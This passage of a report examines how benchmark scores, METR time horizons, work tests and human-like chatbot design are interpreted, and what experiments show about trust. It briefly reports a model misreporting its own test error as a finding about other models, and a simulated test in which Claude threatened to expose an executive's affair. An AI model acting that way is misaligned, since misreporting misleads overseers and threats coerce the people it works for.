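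Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions. The margin is wider when comparing two models, because both scores vary. If one model scores 80% on 200 questions and another scores 84% on a different 200, the margin on the difference is about 7.5 points, so the 4-point lead could easily be chance. Giving both models the same questions usually narrows the margin, because a question that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other.

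The formula also assumes that each question is a separate piece of evidence. If the company had written 20 problems and made ten versions of each by changing the numbers, a model might get all ten versions of a problem right or all ten wrong. The sample would then effectively be 20 problems, and the margin would grow to 17.5 points. The margin of error also doesn't account for a poor choice of problems or a faulty answer key.

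Averaging can hide a difference that matters more to a user than the overall score. The Epoch Capabilities Index merges many benchmarks into one scale. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on this index by 166 to 164, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on the software engineering benchmarks alone. A programmer who read only that Astra was the better model would have chosen the weaker one for the job. Astra's overall lead was also only two points, which is no more than the difference between Epoch's own figures for Fable 5.1, since its newsletter of 23 October 2026 gives that model an overall score of 166 instead of 164.

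### Which people to compare with

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report placed the model "around the top 10% of test-takers" on a simulated bar exam, which American lawyers must pass before they can practise. GPT-4 scored 297, high enough to pass in every jurisdiction that uses the exam (Tech Brew, 2024).

A percentile is the share of a group that scored lower, so it depends on the group. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that GPT-4's reported percentile, near the 90th, came from approximate conversions based on the February exam in Illinois. Many February test-takers failed the exam the previous July and score much lower than test-takers in general. Martínez also estimated the percentile for the same performance in other groups.

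| Compared with | Whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | near the 90th percentile | – |
| July test-takers | about the 68th | about the 48th |
| People taking it for the first time | about the 62nd | about the 42nd |
| People who passed | about the 48th | about the 15th |

GPT-4's score is the same in every row. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* reports that Martínez thinks the fairest comparison is with first-time candidates, or with those who passed if the question is how GPT-4 compares with an actual lawyer. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who first tested GPT-4 on the exam reject his conclusion. Martínez also questioned how they had marked the essays, though he reproduced the multiple-choice score. If the essay marks were too high, the total of 297 was too.

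GPT-4 is now long out of date, but choosing a better group would not have solved the other problem with the claim. A bar exam can leave out most of a lawyer's work because people who pass it can usually also do things it doesn't test, such as noticing that a client has left something out. Examiners know this from long experience with people. They had no such experience with GPT-4, so its score was evidence about exam questions and much weaker evidence about legal practice. (Lay readers often generalise from one success in the same way.)

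### What a 27-hour time horizon means

METR compares models with people by time instead of percentile. The graph of its measure, the time horizon, may be the most widely shared in AI. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers and businesspeople repeatedly posting it, often to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the world's office work.

To calculate a time horizon, METR first pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of 2 and 8 hours give a length of 4 hours. An AI agent then tries each task several times. Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task:

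p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log2 h − log2 t)))

Here t is the time a person needs, p(t) is the agent's chance of success, b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p(t) is 1/2, so h is the task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the same curve with an intercept α and a slope β, which makes h equal to 2 to the power α/β.

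In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks whose answers a program can check. The table shows what a 27-hour horizon would mean if b were 0.6, a value chosen only for illustration.

| Time a skilled person needs | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
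| 8 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 95% |
| 5.4 hours | 80% |
| 27 hours | 50% |
| 54 hours | 35% |
| 108 hours | 23% |

In the 80% row, an 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Dividing that by 0.6 gives 2.31, so 27 hours has to be halved 2.31 times, which gives a task length of about 5.4 hours (27 / 2^2.31). An employer who can accept one failure in five should therefore think in terms of 5-hour tasks, and one who can accept only one in a hundred should think in terms of minutes.

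METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously, though a journalist could easily report this result as "AI works alone for 27 hours". METR bases the figure on how long people took to complete the tasks, and agents are typically several times faster when they succeed. The headline would also omit that the agent fails half the time on tasks of that length, and that its failures are not spread evenly. For example, when GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, it always succeeded on a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user therefore can't assume a 50% chance of success on each new task, because the agent may consistently fail at that kind of task.

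METR also warns against reading an 8-hour horizon as the ability to do a day of a professional's work. The people it times are skilled but new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day, and an employee who knows the project would be faster. The tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. Agents performed substantially worse when METR had people judge their work as a whole than when it was scored automatically. The tasks are also mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and operating a computer. Horizons there also grew exponentially, but their lengths differed, and METR expects them to vary over several orders of magnitude across all valuable work.

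Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described the trend, citing METR, as AI "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months, but it is the time horizon that doubles. On the curve above, doubling the horizon from 27 to 54 hours raises the chance of success on a 27-hour task from 50% to 65%, and on a one-hour task from 95% to 97%. Neither increase makes the AI twice as good, though the first is still large for someone who needs a 27-hour task done.

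### How firm the hours are

A single figure makes the number of hours look much more certain than it is. In January 2026, METR changed its set of tasks and its testing software, and GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model was the same. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a confidence interval of 117 to 480 minutes for the new figure. Of the 31 tasks that take a person 8 hours or more, only 5 had measured human times, and METR estimated the rest.

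These weaknesses matter most for the best models, which can do nearly all the shorter tasks. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, discussed a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, "I don't take the specific number literally". By May, METR had added a warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with those tasks. The 27-hour figure comes from the new tasks.

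Nguyen and Fithian found another problem when they reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. This was roughly true except between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the graph.

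METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing has held up better than its estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the timed professionals were unusually fast or slow, and counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised them by 28–47%. An error that makes every task look twice as long also doubles every horizon, so the time between doublings stays the same. An error that affects only long tasks would change the trend, and ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR introduced one by recruiting better people for harder tasks.

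The claim that "the time horizon on METR's software tasks keeps doubling every few months" is well supported. Kinniment and colleagues put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. This doesn't show whether other work follows the same curve, but their update also looked at tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. However, METR's rating of the best models on this kind of task rose within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

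OpenAI similarly reported that its models did worse on tasks its employees gave them than on METR's original ones. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such internal company figures with METR's measure. At 80% success, the horizons it estimates for METR's tasks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The title goes too far, because Naam estimated METR's measurements of these models from their scores on Epoch's index, and because a graph about one kind of task isn't wrong just because models do worse on another. His numbers are still a good reason not to extend the graph to office work in general.

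### Nearly tied on an index, 17 points apart at work

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, planning research and writing short articles. For each task, Epoch listed the requirements it would expect an employee to meet, and scored each model by the share of requirements the model met. In October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks. The two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

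In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) call a score of 65% "still a failed task", though it would be natural to read it as "AI can do 65% of the work". Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. The missing requirements may also be the hard ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit for the models it was testing so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, and then reported those failures as an important finding about the models. A result with this error could meet most of the other requirements and still be worthless.

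The next round, in November, included newer versions of both models, which were nearly tied on Epoch's index. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on the real tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. None of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and to favour their own output over better work by people.

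This is good evidence that models with equal scores on an index can differ greatly on a particular employer's work, but weaker evidence that Fable 5.2 is better at work in general. If the test had 11 equally weighted tasks, as it did in October, each would contribute about 9 points to the average, so two tasks could account for the whole gap. A benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis puts the models in a different order. It has 206 tasks, built with 14 specialist partners, in fields such as chip design, law and finance. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on it, despite poor results in software engineering. They left out industries such as government and real estate because they wanted to cover the fields where they expect the best models to matter most. The makers of the two tests disagree about which work is valuable.

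Epoch's choice of tasks also makes models look worse. Its staff removed the task of producing a basic chart because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try, and they now partly automate that step. Removing it makes sense for a test meant to track what models can't yet do. But if Epoch removes each task once a model can do it, "no model met our standard on any task" will stay true as long as any tasks are left. Readers need to know about the removed task to interpret that sentence.

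### When a test makes models look worse

*The Illusion of Thinking*, published by Apple researchers in June 2025, drew a negative conclusion about reasoning models from their performance on four puzzles. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The others involved jumping checkers, stacks of blocks and a river crossing. The researchers made each puzzle harder by adding disks or other pieces, and compared reasoning models with similar models that answer directly, such as DeepSeek's R1 with its V3.

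On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, while producing less text. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, the accuracy of both fell to zero. The researchers concluded that reasoning models only delay this collapse and have the same "fundamental limitations" as ordinary ones.

One objection in *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply that soon followed, is that some of the river crossings were impossible. No solution exists for six or more pairs of travellers with a boat that holds three, so the scoring program marked models as failing puzzles that nobody could solve. This is a serious mistake, but it doesn't explain all the failures on that puzzle. Apple's researchers found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed with three pairs, a version that can be solved in 11 moves.

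Another objection is that some answers were too long for the models to write. A tower of n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for 10 disks and 32,767 for 15. If each move takes about 10 tokens, the solution for 15 disks needs more than 300,000, and the models could write at most 64,000. Models also sometimes wrote that they were stopping because the full list would be too long. Failure on the largest towers is therefore meaningless, but the limit can't explain failures on smaller ones, since a solution for 10 disks would need only about 10,000 tokens.

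The scoring rule may explain some of those failures, because one wrong move made the whole answer wrong. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time, however large the tower, would complete 5 disks (31 moves) in 73% of attempts, 7 disks (127 moves) in 28%, and 10 disks about once in 29,000. On a graph this looks like a sudden collapse, although the model is no worse at any single move. Apple's researchers also gave models the procedure for solving the tower, and the models still failed at about the same size. That suggests the models have trouble carrying out a long list of steps without a mistake, which is a real weakness but a narrower one than being unable to reason.

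*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* also reports that when the question asked for a short computer program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote one successfully. This shows that the long list was part of the difficulty, but not that the models worked out the method, because textbooks have used this program as an exercise for decades. More generally, the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, since the tower needs many moves that follow a simple rule, while a river crossing needs few moves but a lot of searching.

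Later models have made the broad reading of Apple's result hard to maintain. The Lean proof checker accepted all 17 million lines of the first proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude. Mantell and Stewart report that in Slay the Spire, a deck-building strategy game, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty within six months. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, taking roughly 40 minutes per task.

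None of these repeats the original experiment. Lean reports an error as soon as it finds one, so a model can fix it, whereas Apple's models had to write out every move in a single answer. This difference is part of why the early result poorly predicted what such systems would achieve. Apple's paper could have claimed only that reasoning models from early 2025 could not write out long puzzle solutions without a mistake. That claim would still be true, though less striking than "the illusion of thinking".

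## How descriptions and displayed reasoning affect trust

How a chatbot is described, how it is designed and whether it displays its reasoning could each raise a person's trust in its answers. Suppose a shop owner is deciding whether to act on a chatbot's answer about sales tax. The owner may have read that the chatbot "reasons", that it "understands tax law" or that it scored 80% on a benchmark. The chatbot may speak in a friendly voice and call itself Alex. It may also display two pages of written reasoning above its answer. Researchers need separate experiments to test the effects of description, design and displayed reasoning.

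The experiments also differ in whether they measure stated trust or reliance, such as what the owner enters on the tax form. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), where XAI stands for explainable AI, suggests that confusing the two may be one reason studies of transparency disagree. Records of real conversations don't solve this problem because, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out, they show what users write next but mostly not what users believe or later decide.

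### Human-like wording

*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* reports the main experiment on wording, a survey of 954 people by Inie, Druga and colleagues. The researchers invented eight pairs of products, such as two personal assistants or two drone systems, and wrote two short pitches for each product. One pitch used human-like wording, in which the product might "know", "decide" or "tell" users something, and the other described the same functions without such words. Participants saw all eight pairs, with one product in each pair described in human-like wording and the other in plain wording. They picked the product they would be more likely to trust, the one likely to give better output, or both.

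The products in a pair were not equally attractive. In the first round, about four in five participants trusted a shopping assistant called Shoppr more than its rival, WardrobEase. But the human-like pitch was assigned to one of the two at random, so Shoppr's popularity raised the totals for both kinds of wording about equally.

When participants chose the product they would trust for themselves, they picked the human-like description 2,544 times and the plain one 2,441 times, or 51% to 49%, a difference that could easily be chance. The result was almost identical when they chose the product they thought would give better output. With this many choices, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points (slightly more or less if one person's choices are related), so the wording can't have had a large average effect on their choices.

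The average hides differences between products. People tended to prefer the human-like pitches for personal assistants and for systems that recommend hobbies or investments, but in the first round they preferred the plain pitches for drones. For the second round, the researchers gave each pair a different type of human-like wording. People still preferred the human-like pitches for personal assistants, but the preference for plain drone pitches disappeared. With so many comparisons, a few would look significant by chance. The result for personal assistants is more believable because it appeared in both rounds.

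The forced choice also limited how much wording could affect the results. Many participants commented that they distrusted both products and had picked the one that could do less damage. One participant was more willing to trust AI to transport goods than to transport people, and the choice of verbs is unlikely to change that. The design would also miss an effect on both products at once. If reading about a system that "decides" makes people trust AI more in general, they still have to choose one of the two, so their choice wouldn't show the added trust.

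In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) tested whether the choice between those two words affects how people judge AI. Some philosophers object to calling a machine trustworthy because they think trust presupposes goodwill or a grasp of moral reasons, and they prefer "reliable". Dorsch and Deroy gave 478 people a definition of one term or the other, followed by three stories about AI that helps drivers plan a route, park and steer. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they blamed the AI, how confident they would feel using it, how much they trusted it in general or whether they intended to use it.

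Only two of 13 comparisons showed a significant difference. The "trustworthy" group expected the technology to be easier to learn, but that result barely passed the usual threshold (p = 0.048), and one such result in 13 would not be surprising by chance. The group also agreed more strongly that these technologies "care about our well-being" (p = 0.003). This is stronger evidence, but the group had just read a definition saying that trustworthy AI "should care about ethical norms", so some may have repeated it. Because everyone saw one of the two labels, the experiment can't show whether either raises trust compared with no label.

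Other descriptions do seem to matter. *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) reports that Khadpe and colleagues found that describing a chatbot with a metaphor that made it sound more or less competent could substantially change how people rated it and whether they wanted to use it, although the chatbot behaved the same. Xu and colleagues introduced a social chatbot either as an intelligent being or as a machine, and users rated it more highly in both cases than with no introduction, perhaps because people like to be told what they are talking to.

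### Voices, names and small talk

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues, 2024) supports critics of human-like design. In the experiment, 2,165 Americans aged 18 to 90 used a simulated language model. Some only read its answers, while others also heard them spoken, and the program called itself either "I" or "the system". People who heard the voice found the system more human-like and rated its information as more accurate. The word "I" also raised accuracy ratings and made the information seem less risky, but only in one of the contexts tested.

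Later experiments with a real chatbot gave a different result. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, first had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes. On a questionnaire, 75% rated the chatbot as at least somewhat conscious. But when people were asked an open question about what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, while 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation and 23% the speed of the replies. Asking people about consciousness may therefore produce opinions they would not otherwise have formed.

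For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 2,400 people in six countries and built four versions of the chatbot. They varied its appearance and manner, for example by giving it a name such as Alex, a human emoji, an informal tone and uneven response times. Separately, they varied its warmth, including whether it showed empathy and asked friendly follow-up questions. On a five-point scale, users rated the version with all these features 0.39 points more human-like than the version with none.

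Participants then played a trust game in which they decided how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot, with a real reward at stake. They entrusted almost exactly the same amount to the most and least human-like versions. A further test ruled out a difference as large as a fifth of a standard deviation, which researchers usually consider small. Stated trust did not rise overall either, but the human-like design led people to send more messages.

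In Brazil, however, human-like design raised stated trust, and in Japan the version with a human-like appearance but no added warmth lowered it. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that the effects of such design depend on culture. That may be true, but each version had only about 100 users per country. The study also compared three versions with the plainest one on six outcomes in six countries, and about five of those 108 comparisons would look significant by chance alone. The researchers describe the country results as exploratory.

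According to the article's detailed results, the most human-like version made the chatbot seem significantly more human only in Brazil, Germany and the United States, although the abstract reports that the design had this effect in every country. In Egypt, India and Japan, the design may have failed to raise trust because it hardly changed how human the chatbot seemed.

These findings are compatible with those of Cohn and colleagues. The later chatbot had no voice, and people talked to it about everyday subjects such as food. The measures also differ, since a trust game tests whether people expect the chatbot to treat them well, while an accuracy rating tests whether they believe what it tells them. The accuracy rating is more relevant to the shop owner with a tax question, who mostly needs to know whether to believe the answer.

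### Do people trust what seems human?

People who find a system human-like usually report trusting it more. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, asked 1,256 people, nearly all of them American, to get investment advice from a simulated adviser. The adviser had a human photo or a picture of a computer, the name David or a code such as "bot#156", and a friendly or mechanical writing style. Each person saw one of the eight combinations, chosen at random.

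Perceived human-likeness correlated with trust in the adviser's competence (0.39) and with emotional trust, a sense of the adviser's warmth and goodwill (0.59). But the combination people were assigned made no significant difference to either kind of trust.

The correlation could arise even if human-likeness doesn't cause trust. A person who enjoyed the conversation may give high marks on every question, and a person who trusts the adviser may come to see it as more human. Reani and colleagues go further than their experiment allows when they write that human-likeness increases trust and argue that the design affects trust indirectly, through how human the adviser seems to each user.

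But the experiment was also too weak to show that they are wrong. The friendly writing style, the most effective of the three features, raised perceived human-likeness by only 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. In these data, each extra point of perceived human-likeness goes with about 0.41 more points of emotional trust. Even if that link were entirely causal, the friendly style would have raised emotional trust by only about 0.12 points (0.29 × 0.41). An experiment of this size would miss a difference that small about half the time.

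People can also trust a system that doesn't seem human to them, such as a pocket calculator. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 2,000 interactions. The system's warmth and apparent grasp of the user's feelings predicted both trust and perceived human-likeness, while its competence predicted only trust.

### Counting misplaced trust

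None of these results show whether the trust was deserved. To find out, researchers must count how many right and how many wrong answers people accept. In the invented example below, a chatbot gives 100 answers, 60 right and 40 wrong, and users see them with or without its written reasoning.

| | Answer only | Answer and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 60) | 45 | 51 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 40) | 20 | 28 |
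| Wrong answers rejected | 20 | 12 |
| Correct decisions (right accepted + wrong rejected) | 65 | 63 |

Here, persuasive reasoning leads users to accept 14 more answers, but eight of those are wrong, so their decisions are slightly worse overall. A questionnaire would show the increase in trust but not the worse decisions.

False trust is the share of wrong answers that users accept. In the example, it rises from 20 out of 40 (50%) to 28 out of 40 (70%). Some researchers use the term for the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which rises from 20 out of 65 (31%) to 28 out of 79 (35%). This second figure depends heavily on how often the chatbot is right. If 90 of its 100 answers were right and users were just as easily persuaded, the 35% would fall to about 8%.

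Whether persuasive reasoning does harm also depends on the chatbot's accuracy. In the example, persuasive reasoning raises acceptance of right answers by 10 percentage points and of wrong answers by 20 points, so the losses outweigh the gains if fewer than two-thirds of the answers are right. If 90 out of 100 answers were right, the same users would average 79.5 correct decisions instead of 72.5. But this counts every mistake equally, and one wrong answer about a medicine's dose could outweigh many right ones.

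### What people do with displayed reasoning

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, ran this kind of count with real answers. They had DeepSeek's R1 answer science and maths problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow much of an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problems. Each judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents per correct judgment.

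The researchers divided the participants into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answers. The other four each saw the answers plus R1's full written reasoning, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. Another model wrote these arguments after R1 answered.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that were wrong | Correct decisions |
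|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.1% |
| Full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.5% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 57.5% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

The table in Palod and colleagues' article shows that people who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers than those who saw only the answer, and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. Those who saw a summary accepted slightly fewer wrong answers. These results don't support the abstract's claim that written reasoning made people accept answers "regardless of their correctness". Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and it was highest in the group that saw no explanation. They mention this in a footnote and attribute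 it to the participants' limited knowledge.

The full reasoning could have raised acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points without the study detecting it. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the margin of error on the difference between two groups is roughly 14 points, and somewhat more if each person's judgments are correlated. The 15-point rise for right answers is only slightly larger than its margin of error.

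On problems that participants said they couldn't solve, they judged 46.7% of the answers correctly without an explanation and 58.9% with the full reasoning. If this improvement is real, they may have learned something from the reasoning. The reasoning needn't be faithful to help them, because a sound argument is evidence for an answer even if the model found the answer another way. The shop owner who can follow a tax calculation can check it without knowing what happened inside the chatbot.

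However, participants were poor at judging how the AI had reached an answer. They reported that the argument for the answer had helped them understand this in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for R1's own reasoning. But a different model had written that argument afterwards, so it couldn't have been how R1 reached the answer. Displayed explanations can therefore give people false beliefs about how a system reached its answer, even when they don't lead people to accept more wrong answers.

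In the study by Palod and colleagues, participants accepted 86.7% of the answers whose written reasoning they called helpful, and judged 55.8% of those answers correctly. When they called the reasoning unhelpful, they accepted 35.6% of the answers and judged 66.7% correctly. Palod and colleagues conclude that more convincing reasoning makes people worse at spotting mistakes. But participants rated the reasoning after judging the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion.

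The clearest result is that people who saw only the argument for an answer had about 1.7 times the odds of accepting it when it was wrong, compared with people who saw arguments for both sides. Adding the argument against an answer seems to reduce false trust, at least compared with showing only the argument for it.

Other experiments better support the claim that explanations persuade people of wrong answers. Palod and colleagues report that Kim and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers to general-knowledge questions. People relied less on the wrong answers when they saw sources or could notice inconsistencies in the explanation. However, *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites research in which citations raised trust even when they gave the answer little support. *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), a study of systems that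 look up documents before they answer, also found that the responses people trusted were not always the better ones.

The wording of the displayed text also matters. In *Watching AI Think*, people discussed a habit or a troubling feeling with a chatbot. Before each suggestion, some of them saw a "thinking" panel for five seconds, with a statement about either offering empathy or relying on expert knowledge. The instructions for generating the suggestions were the same for everyone. Participants saw the chatbot with the expert panel as trustworthy and competent, and the one with the empathetic panel as warm and caring. To those who saw no panel, the chatbot seemed to make little effort. Although the product presents a sentence such as "I aim to provide the user with expert guidance" as thinking, it contains no reasoning that anyone could check. It is more like a name or a friendly voice than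 like R1's pages of algebra.

Real written reasoning can also make people more doubtful. *ReTrace* (2025) tested ways of displaying a model's reasoning as a diagram. It reports that some participants grew less confident after reading the model's repeated self-checks and hesitations, while most others felt more confident because they understood the reasoning better. The questions were easy, and participants judged about nine in ten answers correctly whichever display they saw, so the study can't show whether doubt or confidence was the better response.

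Revealing a model's inconsistency has no simple effect on trust either. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, showed 19 people ten answers to the same question instead of one, so they could see that the model's answers vary. They found no significant change in trust, though so small a study could only have detected a large one. Several participants checked the answers against one another, as the researchers had hoped, but one took the variety as a sign that the model was "really knowledgeable".

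### Why the effects differ

A newspaper's description of a chatbot and the chatbot's voice are the same whether its next answer is right or wrong. If they affect reliance, they will tend to make people accept more answers of both kinds. Written reasoning differs for every answer, so it can help people tell right answers from wrong ones if the mistakes are visible and the reader knows enough to see them. This may be why the full reasoning in Palod and colleagues' study raised acceptance only for right answers, and why an argument written to support an answer whether or not it was right did less well.

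A chatbot can seem human without seeming more competent. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' experiment, the human-like design had no significant effect on how competent or intelligent people thought the chatbot was, and the researchers suggest that this is why trust stayed the same. Kadambi and colleagues' results and the expert panel in *Watching AI Think* both fit this explanation. If this explanation is right, saying that a chatbot "understands tax law" should raise trust more than saying that it "is happy to help", because only the first phrase is about ability.

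The evidence on wording is more mixed. In the first round of an experiment by Inie and colleagues, people chose descriptions with words for thinking, such as "know" and "decide", 56.5% of the time. In the second round, when the same kind of words described other products, the figure was 49.8%. The wording didn't make people trust every product more.

The studies disagree partly because researchers gave people different tasks. Participants chose between two imaginary products, rated a voice, gave points to a chatbot or judged an exam answer for money, and these tasks differ too much for the results to show which cause is strongest. Neither Inie and colleagues nor Dorsch and Deroy had participants use a working system, so their findings concern stated attitudes. Those findings are good evidence against a large average effect of human-like wording on the choice between products, but they don't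 show whether a shop owner who has read that a chatbot "understands" will check its answers less often.

To separate the effects of the description, the voice and the displayed reasoning on trust, researchers could vary each independently while giving people the same mixture of right and wrong answers. Detecting a rise in the acceptance of wrong answers from 54% to 59% would take roughly 1,500 judgments of wrong answers in each group, about 15 times as many as Palod and colleagues collected.

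## How descriptions affect expectations, blame and fear

Critics of human-like wording warn that it can lead people to expect more of AI in general, blame the machine instead of its maker for a mistake, or fear that nobody can control it. A shop owner who reads that a chatbot "understands tax law" may react in any of these ways even if they trust its next answer no more than before. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested these warnings on 815 people in the United States.

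### Two versions of the same articles

The researchers chose three published articles about language models and three about recommendation systems, the programs that pick what Netflix or Amazon shows a customer. They cut each set down to seven or eight pages and wrote two versions. In the human-like version, the system acts, and the verbs normally describe people. In the plain version, people use the system, or the verb is less human. For example, the human-like version of a magazine feature says that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version refers to "the mechanisms behind them".

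The researchers wanted articles that were neither for nor against AI, so that readers would not react to an article's opinion instead of its wording. (One of the articles was OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, which is not obviously neutral.)

A fifth packet contained unedited excerpts from three articles about AI's dangers: a paper on catastrophic risks, a newspaper report on the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and Anthropic's account of a simulated test in which Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair. The researchers included this packet to check whether one reading session could change anyone's views. Without it, a finding of no effect might only mean that the questionnaire wasn't sensitive enough to detect one.

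Each participant read one randomly assigned packet and answered questions before and after reading it. The questions asked who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of AI, whether AI will replace doctors, teachers and other people, how far testing can make AI safe, and whether AI is good for society. The answers gave 13 outcome measures, one of which was an average of six others. The researchers excluded people who had a computer science degree, had taken an AI course, or got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right.

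The study measured the effect of wording as the average change among readers of the human-like version minus the average change among readers of the plain one. Comparing changes was wise because, before reading, the two groups assigned to the language model packets differed by 0.36 points on a five-point scale in how good they thought AI was for society.

### What changed readers' minds

An ordinary significance test can't distinguish "there is no effect" from "there is too little data to tell". Hou and colleagues therefore used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predicted the results:

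Bayes factor = probability of the results if wording has an effect / probability of the results if it has none

A Bayes factor of 1/5 for an effect means the data are five times as likely if wording makes no difference as if it does. Researchers also report this as a Bayes factor of 5 for no effect. A reader who started with even odds should then put the chance of no effect at five in six. Hou and colleagues call a factor above 3 moderate evidence, one above 10 strong evidence, and anything between 1/3 and 3 inconclusive.

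When the researchers combined the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect of human-like wording on 12 of the 13 outcomes, with Bayes factors from 3.8 to 9.2. The result for the remaining outcome, whether AI will be as good as human teachers within 10 to 20 years, was inconclusive. The danger packet, in contrast, clearly changed some views. The Bayes factor was 147,324 for a change in how people saw AI's effect on society and 36.87 for a change in their confidence in safety testing. The table shows the average change on three of the five-point measures.

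| Packet | AI is good for society | Testing can make AI safe | Humans may lose control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like | +0.13 | +0.18 | −0.29 |
| Language models, plain | +0.13 | +0.27 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like | +0.10 | +0.16 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, plain | +0.05 | +0.13 | −0.69 |
| Dangers of AI | −0.40 | −0.32 | −0.14 |

The last two columns need care because the researchers asked different questions before and after the reading. For example, one earlier statement about control was that humans may rely too much on AI, while one later statement was that humans may be unable to turn it off. Agreement fell in every group, probably because the later statements were more extreme.

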